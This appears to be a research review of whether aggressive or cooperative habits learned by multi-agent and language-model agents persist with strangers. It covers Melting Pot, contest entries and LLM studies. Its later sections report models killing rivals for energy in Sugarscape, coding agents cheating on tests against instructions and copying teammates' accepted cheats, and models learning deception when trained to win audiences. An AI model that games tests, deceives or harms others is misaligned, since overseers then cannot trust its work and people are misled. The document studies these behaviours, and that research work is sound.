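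Comparing the agents with a native baseline doesn't fully rule out self-defense as the reason they keep shooting. The native agents, which were trained in the rich world, may never have learned to aim, so they might rarely shoot even when a rival attacks them. The transferred agent would then have a high retained share only because it is better at defending itself.

Pairing the transferred agent with a peaceful player is more informative. In the rich world of the example, attacking a player that never shoots loses the agent apples and isn't needed for self-defense. The agent might still shoot first because every rival in training soon shot at it, but that would also be a habit from training that no longer helps. Leibo and colleagues included this pairing in their matches, and a count of the shots fired in it would largely answer our question.

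### How Melting Pot tests agents with strangers

Cross-play tests pair agents that trained separately. The best-known collection of these tests is Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent games. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 21 games and about 85 test scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios.

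A scenario combines a game with a background population, a group of players that the tested agents have never met. The tested agents, called the focal population, may train in the game without limit, but only with each other. No player's policy changes during the test. The tests are therefore zero-shot with respect to the background players, but the map and rules are familiar.

The score is the average reward of the focal players. If three focal players earn 10, 20 and 30, the score is 20, whatever the background players earn. To compare scores across games, the researchers rescale them so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst agent often acts at random, and the best is often an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario.

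In resident mode, focal players are the majority, and the test checks whether their way of playing still works when a few unfamiliar players are present. In visitor mode, focal players are the minority and have to cope with how an established group already plays. A third mode, universalization, fills every place in the game with copies of one focal policy to reveal behavior that works for one player but causes trouble when everyone does it.

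### Agents raised among fighters

One of the games, Territory: Rooms, tests aggression directly. Nine players start in separate rooms whose walls are the resource. A player claims a piece of wall by touching it or using a claiming beam, and 100 steps later the piece begins to produce reward at random intervals. Players also have a zapping beam that can permanently destroy walls or remove another player for the rest of the episode, which frees everything that player had claimed. A zap earns nothing by itself, so attacking can be a means to reward, as in Gathering.

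The Melting Pot researchers trained the background players alongside other agents that had a special incentive to zap and destroy as much as possible. The background players had only the ordinary reward for territory and still mainly tried to claim walls, but they learned to be fairly aggressive too. This supports the idea that agents attack partly in response to the attacks of others.

In resident mode, one of these aggressors joins eight focal players. Agents trained with A3C, a standard policy-gradient method, earned 236 each among themselves and 186 when an aggressor replaced one of them. This drop is consistent with the aggressor continuing to attack unfamiliar players who had not provoked it. But any newcomer can also lower a group's score just by claiming walls the group would have claimed, and the results don't separate the two effects.

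Visiting eight aggressors was much harder. Among agents that had not trained on the scenario, the A3C agents did best, but they earned only 27. The exploiter earned 273, more than any focal population earned among its own members. According to Leibo and colleagues, the aggressors are so likely to fight one another that a visitor often does best by waiting for a battle and then invading the areas the losers leave behind. A visitor that had learned to keep to its own room would miss this chance.

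Universalization is the scenario designed to expose overly aggressive policies. When all nine players are copies of an agent that attacks its neighbors, they destroy the walls and remove one another, and nobody earns much. The A3C agents earned 230 here, almost as much as in training, so they were probably not very aggressive toward one another. Agents trained with another algorithm, V-MPO, earned only 56, which might have been because they were fighting or because they were bad at claiming walls. Strangely, they earned 128 each when an aggressor replaced one of them, and the reason isn't clear from reward scores alone.

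### Fighters whose reward for fighting has ended

King of the Hill, another Melting Pot game, contains a rare case of trained fighters that kept their policies after the reward for fighting ended. Two teams of four shoot at each other, and a team earns reward for every step in which it controls the hill, an area in the center of the map. Some of the background players trained with a different reward, which gave them a point only for eliminating an opponent while their own team held the hill. In the tests, only the ordinary reward applied.

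The players trained this way with V-MPO kept fighting in the tests. They waited where opponents re-enter the game and shot them there, a tactic called spawn camping. This shows that a fighting style can persist under a new reward. The result is less surprising given that a policy in Melting Pot doesn't receive its reward as an input, so a frozen policy can't respond when only the reward changes.

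The fighting also remained useful. A focal team trained with V-MPO on the ordinary reward played almost evenly against background players trained in the same way, averaging −3, but averaged −156 against the spawn campers. So players that had learned to eliminate opponents for points were harder to beat than players trained on the ordinary reward. Their attacks no longer earned reward directly, but still helped the team take the hill. They also differed from the attacks in Gathering, which had not earned reward directly even in training.

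Melting Pot often trains background players with a special reward for a certain behavior, and its method depends on that behavior continuing in tests where the reward no longer applies. In one apple game, its designers penalized players for crossing an invisible line, so that each would learn to stay on its own side of a room and be a reliable partner later.

You can't tell how often trained habits last from the finished background populations alone, and you would probably overestimate how reliably they carry over to games with unfamiliar players, because the researchers selected for the behavior they wanted. They watched candidate players in 10 to 30 episodes with other bots, some of them unfamiliar, and rejected any that failed to cause the event they had been trained to cause.

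### Peaceful agents among attackers

Agents trained to cooperate can also keep cooperating with players who don't. Melting Pot trained some agents on their own reward and others on the average reward of the whole group, which encourages each agent to help the rest. It tested both kinds in Commons Harvest: Open, a 16-player version of the Commons Game, in which apples stop regrowing once a patch is bare. The unfamiliar players in these tests zap often and harvest without restraint. The table gives the average reward of the focal players.

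| Focal agents | No strangers | Two strangers | Six strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, own reward | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| A3C, shared reward | 51.2 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| V-MPO, own reward | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| V-MPO, shared reward | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |

Agents trained on shared reward did three to four times as well as the others when they played only with each other, because they left enough apples to regrow. Most of this advantage disappeared with two strangers in the game, and with six they did worse than the selfish agents. The selfish agents lost almost nothing when strangers joined, presumably because they would have stripped the map of apples anyway.

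The designers' solution to these scenarios is to zap the strangers whenever they come too close to a patch. Agents that had only played with considerate partners had little reason to learn this. Their training taught them that it was safe not to attack, just as training among agents that zap each other can teach them to treat every rival as a threat. However, the scores don't show whether the agents failed to zap the strangers or tried and missed, and some of the loss would have occurred anyway because the strangers ate so much.

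Leibo and colleagues explain their Stag Hunt results similarly, arguing that agents trained on shared reward learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In this game, two players who both choose "stag" earn 4 each, a player who chooses "hare" earns 2 whatever the other does, and a player who chooses stag against hare earns nothing. Among players who mostly chose hare, agents trained on shared reward with an algorithm called OPRE earned 2.4, compared with 26.4 for OPRE agents trained on their own reward.

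But exploitation can't be the whole explanation, because the shared-reward agents also earned less than half as much as the selfish ones (16.4 against 34.1) when they visited a population that mostly chose stag, where there were no defectors to exploit them. Sharing reward makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped, so some of these agents may have been less skilled.

### Killing the outsider

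Developers can also make agents aggressive toward strangers if that raises the score. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 public contest based on Melting Pot. In the final round, 23 teams competed on 51 hidden scenarios from four games, including Territory: Rooms. Eight teams beat the best earlier agents.

Many high-scoring teams did well at the expense of the background players. In one recorded episode of Territory: Rooms, two focal agents killed the only outsider and then divided the territory between them. The organizers wanted to reward cooperation with strangers, but the ranking counted only the focal players' reward. They concluded that they should have used several measures of welfare, including how well the background players did.

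The winning entry consisted of rules written by hand, so we know when it attacks. In Territory: Rooms, its agents first turn and fire their claiming beams in a fixed sequence, and they treat any neighbor that doesn't do the same as an outsider. They then try to bring reachable outsiders within range of their zapping beams, and from step 70 they break through walls to reach more territory. Another team's rules made its agents more aggressive at steps 100 and 200, whoever the neighbors were. Such rules show that agents can get a high Melting Pot score while attacking every stranger on sight, but they are designed to win and don't show what learning agents do.

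The contest's practice scenarios came close to testing for needless attacks. In one, a player that does nothing joins the focal agents, and in another, focal agents visit a group of such players. An idle player claims no walls and never shoots, so killing it gains an attacker little except perhaps a clear path. An agent following the winning rules would hunt it anyway. The number of idle players a trained agent killed would be good evidence of leftover aggression, but the published results contain only rewards, with no counts of attacks or punishments.

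One team of contestants saw its agents' attacks fade during training. In Allelopathic Harvest, players plant berries of different colors, and berries of one color ripen faster the more of them there are. The team rewarded its agents for eating berries, planting red ones, and killing anyone who planted another color, and penalized them slightly for killing anyone who planted red. After some training among themselves, the agents all planted red, so no kill could earn a reward, and they forgot the value of zapping other players. The team brought the attacks back by filling 8 of the 16 places, and later 12, with players that acted at random.

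This is one team's remark about its own training, without measurements. The team also rewarded the attack directly, whereas attacks in Gathering earned no direct reward. Still, the remark suggests that an agent that keeps learning in a rich, peaceful world might stop shooting there and also forget when shooting is useful.

### The same kind of contest with language models

A later contest tested agents in conversation instead of grid worlds. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how 25 teams built agents around the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The agents played text games in which, for example, workers decide whether to join a strike, or two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. As in Melting Pot, the teams didn't know which situations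 and partners their agents would meet while building them.

The average cooperation score was 0.426 out of a theoretical maximum of 1. Agents found it particularly hard to persuade others, follow conventions and discourage antisocial behavior. Each of these demands lowered an average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The lowest-scoring agents were also typically weak at discouraging antisocial behavior.

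None of these agents had learned to attack in a game where attacking brought reward, so the results can't show whether such a habit persists. They are relevant mainly because they show a second way agents can fail with strangers, in which a peaceful agent may be unable to stop others from behaving badly, much like the shared-reward agents in Commons Harvest. Smith and colleagues tested only one small model, far weaker than the best models of 2026, and they warn that some agents may have failed because the model sometimes produced no meaningful output.

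### Agents that adjust while they play

A frozen policy can change its behavior toward a new player if training has taught it to find out who it is playing with. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of 100 rounds, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in the current round, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

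The best strategy over the whole game depends on the other player. In Melting Pot's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and mutual defection earns each 1. If only one player defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. If the other player starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's last move, the agent earns 300 over 100 rounds by always cooperating, but 4 + 99 = 103 by always defecting. If the other player always cooperates, the agent can earn 400 by always defecting.

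Weis and colleagues trained agents that could use the full history of the current game, including their own rewards. The agents played half of their games against other learning agents and half against simple opponents. Each simple opponent had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced. They came to cooperate with one another under both learning algorithms that the researchers tried.

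When the researchers removed the simple opponents, the learning agents ended up defecting against each other. The same happened when the researchers kept the varied opponents but told each agent at the start whom it was facing, so it didn't need to work out an opponent's strategy from its moves.

To explain this, Weis and colleagues broke the process into steps. They first trained an agent only against the simple opponents. It learned to recognize an opponent's strategy within a game and switch to the best reply, without changing its weights. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. Because the first agent adapted to its opponent, the second learned to extort it, pushing it to cooperate on unfair terms. Finally, they trained two such extorters against each other. Each pushed the other toward cooperation, at first within single games and then, as training continued,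 through changes to the other's weights.

The first step matters most for an attacking agent. Shah and colleagues' agent, which followed a misleading guide, could see its own penalties but had never learned to treat them as a reason to leave. Weis and colleagues' agents had learned from many games that the same move can be right against one opponent and wrong against another. A combat agent with similar training might fire a few times, find that a rival neither shoots back nor competes for its apples, and stop, even though its policy is frozen.

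An agent that adjusts well would drop only the attacks that don't increase its reward, so it might still attack. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to a player that always cooperates is to defect, and in a version of Gathering where apples are scarce, the best reply to a defenseless rival is to tag it. Such an agent may also be easier to exploit, as the frozen agent in the second step was.

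This experiment also differs greatly from a combat game. The Prisoner's Dilemma has two actions and shows the result of each choice immediately, while an attack in Gathering takes many steps and brings its benefit later. Most importantly, training varied the opponents but not the payoffs. An agent trained this way could learn to adapt to new players and still fail to adapt to a new supply of food, for the same reason that varied mazes didn't teach agents to look for cheese outside its usual corner.

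### Changing the payoffs as well as the players

Most of the cross-play tests described here change only the players, not the rules of the game. Changing the players still affects the reward for attacking, since a hostile neighbor makes it worthwhile to shoot back, while shooting an idle one is pointless. But no scenario gives plentiful food to agents that learned to fight over scarce food. The Gathering matches did change the food supply, but their attack counts are missing.

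Reward is also a poor substitute for a count of attacks, because an agent loses little by shooting a rival already in its sights. A low score is just as ambiguous, as with the V-MPO agents in Territory: Rooms. The background players' reward would help, because it falls when focal agents harm them, but it also falls when focal agents eat faster without attacking.

Counting attacks would take little extra work. Melting Pot's games already record an event whenever one player zaps another, and the designers use these events to train background players. Researchers could train agents in an apple game where apples are scarce, freeze them, and then place them in a version where apples are plentiful, with a player that does nothing, a player that eats but never zaps, or a player that zaps. For comparison, agents trained with plentiful apples from the start would face the same three players.

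An agent that shoots only at the shooter is probably defending itself. If it also shoots at the player that eats, it may still be treating every competitor for apples as a threat to its food. If it shoots at the idle player too, neither explanation is likely. In matches with the shooter, it would help to count separately the shots an agent fires before its rival's first shot, because any later shot could be a reply.

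## Evidence from language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can attack in a game it has never trained on. Its behavior depends on the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the prompt (the text it receives before it acts), so its hostility can have three sources. The model may have picked it up in earlier training, mostly from text that people wrote. The prompt may contain something that encourages it, such as advice from previous games. Or the model may have learned it when a developer trained it further on a contest.

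How long the hostility lasts depends partly on its source. Advice in the prompt stops influencing the model as soon as it is deleted, but a habit stored in the weights remains in every new game. Only further training on a contest resembles what happened to the agents in Gathering.

### Attacks without combat training

Some models attack when food runs out, even though nobody has trained them to fight over it. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight models into a version of Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents gather resources on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stand still, and it dies if it runs out. The prompt set no goal, but it mentioned that an agent could kill another one nearby to get its energy. Unlike the agents in Gathering, the models therefore didn't have to discover why an attack might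 help.

In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it immediately killed the other and then stood still. The researchers ran the test with a plain prompt and with a version that added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." The table shows how often the agents attacked.

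| Model | Version from | Plain prompt | "Game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | May 2025 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | April 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami swap the two results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in their discussion, but the rest of their paper agrees with the table. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most inclined to share, giving away energy in 83.3% of trials with the plain prompt. One attacker sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive."

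The percentages are imprecise because they probably come from only six trials per model and prompt. Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations also fit six trials. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials with the plain prompt and in one of six with the extra sentence. If that sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear about 8% of the time. The rates of zero are uncertain too, because a model that attacks in one trial out of five has about a 7% chance of not attacking in any of 12 trials.

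Masumori and Ikegami interpret these results as genuine survival instincts, which they trace to the survival reasoning found throughout human writing. Either way, the attacks are not a leftover combat habit, because the models had never been rewarded for attacking in this world. The researchers also did not bring the food back to see whether the attacks would stop. GPT-4o's weights were the same under both prompts, so the drop in its attacks, if real, came from a single sentence in the prompt. The model was then responding to its situation as it understood it from the text.

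Describing a task as a game doesn't reliably make models gentler, either. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), language models played a game of conquest and negotiation, and the harmless-looking setting was enough to bring out deception and betrayal that they would refuse if asked directly.

Newer models also respond strongly to the rules. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), 65% of games between four models' agents ended in war under the basic rules, and 42.5% when the agents could talk to each other. When the agents knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. This looks like a response to incentives, since a known end removes the future in which restraint could be rewarded. The change was greatest for Anthropic's Sonnet, whose war rate rose by 100 percentage points, so it must have gone from no wars to war in every game with no training in between.

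Attack rates from 2025 may be a poor guide to the models of late 2026. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across four generations of OpenAI models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's models. The newest Google models cooperated throughout as long as they could be punished, but always defected once nobody could punish them, so even a high cooperation rate can depend on the threat of retaliation.

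### A key with no door

Earlier training can also leave a model inclined to pursue an object that is usually useful but has no use in the present task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, a text map of a small maze and asked it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

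The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves brought it closer to the key. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal and the key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, although it gained nothing by doing so.

The second figure has to be compared with runs without the key, because the model might have preferred that path anyway. When Arghal and colleagues ran the same maze without the key, the model's routes were often quite different, which suggests that the key influenced its choice. The model reached the goal slightly less often with the key present (71.4% of runs against 75.5%), but with about 100 runs of each kind, that difference could be due to chance.

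Arghal and colleagues' model only partly resembles the agents in Keys and Chests, which collected more keys than they could use. Those agents had learned to collect keys through reward. Arghal and colleagues did no training, so their model's tendency to take keys came from its earlier training or from the prompt, which explained what keys and doors do. The model also left the key behind in most runs where fetching it required a detour, and was much more likely to take it when it was on a shortest path. This pattern resembles attacks that don't reduce the agent's reward, which it therefore has no incentive to stop.

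### Advice from earlier games

A model with fixed weights can carry a lesson from one game to the next if someone writes the lesson into its prompt. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tried to teach cooperation this way to groups of four models that included Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, but the lessons made the groups do worse.

The final game was a ten-round public goods game with four players. In each round, every player got 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by 60% and the players shared it equally, so each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to the player who gave it and 1.6 to the group as a whole. Players could then spend tokens to punish one another, and each token spent took 3 from the target.

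Some groups first played a three-round prisoner's dilemma in pairs, then one with four players, and then a short public goods game without punishment. After each game, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote a lesson of two or three sentences, which the researchers put at the top of the next prompts. Defection usually pays in such short games, and Claude's lessons reflected this. After the four-player prisoner's dilemma, for example, it described defecting from the first round as the dominant strategy.

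| Preparation for the final game | Average payoff in tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 |
| All the games, in random order | 182.0 |
| All the games, from simple to complex | 153.6 |
| The same, with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

Groups that went through the full series earned 27.4% less than groups with no preparation. The loss disappeared when the researchers kept the games but replaced Claude's lessons with neutral lines such as "Consider your options carefully". With Claude's lessons, 62% of the agents' written reasoning showed what the researchers call learned pessimism, such as references to inevitable betrayal, compared with less than 5% with the neutral lines.

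Claude had specified when its lessons applied, such as in three-round games or games without punishment. A DeepSeek agent still used the lesson about the four-player prisoner's dilemma to justify defecting from the first round onward in the ten-round game. Unlike an agent trained only under scarcity, this agent had the condition in its prompt but overlooked it.

Punishment, the closest thing to an attack in this game, must account for part of the loss. If all four players contribute nothing and punish nobody, each ends up with 200 tokens. The pessimistic groups averaged 153.6, so their members must have lost an average of at least 46 tokens each through punishment. This doesn't prove that the lessons made the agents punish more, because groups without preparation may have punished just as much and made up for it with larger contributions.

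Madmoun and Lahlou also list a cooperation rate of 0.0% for both the groups with Claude's lessons and those with neutral ones. This can't mean that nobody contributed, because players in the neutral groups could not have averaged 251.1 tokens without contributing at least 85 of the 200 they received. The rate may refer to something narrower, such as the last round, and the payoffs are better evidence.

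The neutral groups earned 39 tokens more than the groups without preparation, although they apparently began the final game knowing no more. A language model has information about an earlier game only if the prompt includes it. Either a bland line of advice helps by itself, or the two sets of runs differed in some other way. The content of the lessons clearly mattered, but its effect could be larger or smaller than 27.4%, depending on which group is the right comparison.

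Madmoun and Lahlou caution that their series started with games that reward defection, and that one starting with cooperative games might have had the opposite effect. They used lessons from a single AI model and only four kinds of player, and they did no fine-tuning.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The prompt can also contain bad examples. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. Their instructions were not to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

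Vaid then gave agents a second problem without showing them any teammates' work. When the problem came in the same conversation, 70% of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model's weights never changed, so the habit seems to have depended mostly on the text of the conversation.

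Cheating could still get the second program accepted, so these agents were repeating something that worked. Two other experiments come closer to testing whether agents keep cheating once it is no longer rewarded. In one, Vaid wrote in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. The share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. However, the automatic check would have rejected an honest program, so cheating remained the only way to get one accepted. In the other, an AI reviewer read the programs and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

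Whether cheating carries over depends on the setting and the model. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors, without labels showing what the system had accepted. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy even an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so earlier training can also make a model resistant to bad examples.

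### Learning to deceive by trying to win

When training rewards winning, a model can learn harmful means of winning that nobody rewarded directly. This is closer to how the agents in Gathering learned to attack. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In one variant, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

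The models had instructions to stay truthful, and the audience's choice alone decided which version won. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for false or misleading claims. These are the shares of texts with such claims before and after training that included the audience's thoughts.

| Text | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
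| Campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou often report relative changes, which sound more dramatic than absolute ones. For example, the 14.0% increase in misleading sales pitches from Llama was a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts increased much more, to nearly three times its previous level.

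The deception may not have helped the models win. Qwen's sales pitches were misleading more often after training, but they beat its earlier pitches only 50.5% of the time. Llama's posts won more often after training and contained less disinformation. El and Zou find that misbehavior and success rose together in most cases, but training may have made the texts more vivid in general, with false details as a side effect.

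After training the models, the researchers tested them on new products, candidates and news stories in the same contests, where the aim was still to win over the audience. The experiment therefore shows how models can learn a harmful tactic that isn't directly rewarded, but not whether they would stop using it once it no longer helped. To test that, researchers could give the trained models a task where exaggeration can only hurt, such as writing a product description for a buyer who will check every claim.

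### From Tic-Tac-Toe to a cooperative card game

Training on a competitive game doesn't have to make a model a worse partner. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, with reinforcement learning on games it played against itself. They then tested it on games it had not trained on, including Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give hints to earn a joint score.

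A model trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe steadily improved at a small version of Hanabi during its training. Its final score was 50.5, compared with 55.6 for a model trained on that version of Hanabi. On a harder version that neither had trained on, they scored 29.8 and 33.9, respectively. Yuan and colleagues suggest that Tic-Tac-Toe taught the model general skills, such as planning from turn to turn.

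These scores don't show whether the model had become more or less inclined to harm others. Players in Hanabi share one score, so even a completely selfish player does best by helping. Tic-Tac-Toe also has no attack that a player could carry over to Hanabi. The experiment does rule out the idea that competitive training always makes a model treat the next player as an opponent, since such a model would presumably give bad hints.

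Training against one fixed expert made the model much less flexible than training against itself. A model that learned poker this way still played poker fairly well but scored 0 in all five other games, including Hanabi and Tic-Tac-Toe. These scores look more like incompetence than a competitive habit carried over from poker, since the model may have stopped making sensible or even legal moves.

### Cooperation that survives a hostile prompt

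In the reverse case, training a model to cooperate had a stronger effect than instructing it to exploit others. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on a team version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two teams of five choose whether to cooperate or defect for ten rounds, and the members of each team argue and then vote. The training examples came from a larger model, Kimi-K2, which reasoned toward cooperation and tried to persuade its teammates.

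Adding one trained agent to four ordinary ones raised a team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. A team of five trained agents cooperated 95.6% of the time. Five agents built on the same model but trained on general reasoning problems cooperated only 31% of the time, so the higher rate depended on the content of the training.

Hsing and colleagues then moved the trained model, without further training, to a different version of Sugarscape from the one with the killings. Each of its 100 agents needs both sugar and spice to live but uses up one of them much faster, so agents depend on trade. After agreeing to a trade, an agent can honor it or cheat. The researchers ran one population of trained agents and one of ordinary agents, and gave both the same prompt, telling them to put self-interest first and trust nobody.

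The trained agents completed a trade in 91.5% of their encounters, compared with 21.6% for the ordinary agents. Of the trained agents, 85% died of old age, compared with 13% of the ordinary agents. The behavior carried over to a game with different rules and persisted despite a prompt that encouraged the opposite.

This is the best evidence here that social behavior stored in a model's weights can persist when the setting changes. But cooperation also paid in the new setting, since an agent that didn't trade would probably starve. The trained agents may have cooperated out of habit, or because they had become better at seeing that trade was in their interest. Testing which explanation is right would require a setting where cooperative agents starve and selfish ones survive.

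Hsing and colleagues used the same method to train another agent to argue for defection. When they placed it among ordinary agents built on Llama-3.1-8B, those agents' cooperation rate dropped from 62% to 13%. The experiment used only the team game, so it doesn't show whether the trained agent would have kept defecting in Sugarscape.

Some of the trained agents' influence on their teammates lasted after they were removed. The experiment replaced them with ordinary agents in teams that had reached a high level of cooperation. In teams that had contained three trained agents, the cooperation rate fell from 100% to 82.5%, still far above the usual 24.8%. The ordinary agents' weights had not changed, but they could see the result of the previous round, and a cooperative result may be enough to make them cooperate again. These teams may also have been easier to persuade than average. Those with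 one trained agent had cooperated 92.6% of the time before the replacement, compared with the usual 62.2% for teams with one trained agent.

### Training on combat and testing for cooperation

No published study appears to have trained a language model on a combat game and then tested whether it cooperates once cooperation pays better. But researchers have trained models on other conflicts of interest. For example, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a prisoner's dilemma to act as either a purely self-interested player or a moral one.

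Much of the work that trains models on competitive games was not designed to test whether attacks persist after they stop being useful. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 336 variants of zero-sum games, trained models on them, and measured the benefit on 13 reasoning tests, where one small model's average score rose from 45.5 to 64.9. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) studies a setting closer to conflict, in which players hide their roles and try to mislead one another. The trained models kept their advantage against opponents they had not met in training, but reading and influencing others still helped them win those games.

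Results from models that never trained to fight, such as those in the Concordia contest, would be a risky substitute for the missing evidence. A model's ordinary behavior could also fail to show the effects of combat training, much as some models misbehaved mainly when a question mentioned fish or the sea.

Models can at least learn to treat different partners differently. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on social dilemmas with a method called Advantage Alignment. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it earned close to the full reward for cooperation when it played copies of itself or a partner that always cooperated, and it defected against a partner that always defected. As in the tests of Weis and colleagues' agents, only the partner changed, and the payoffs stayed the same.
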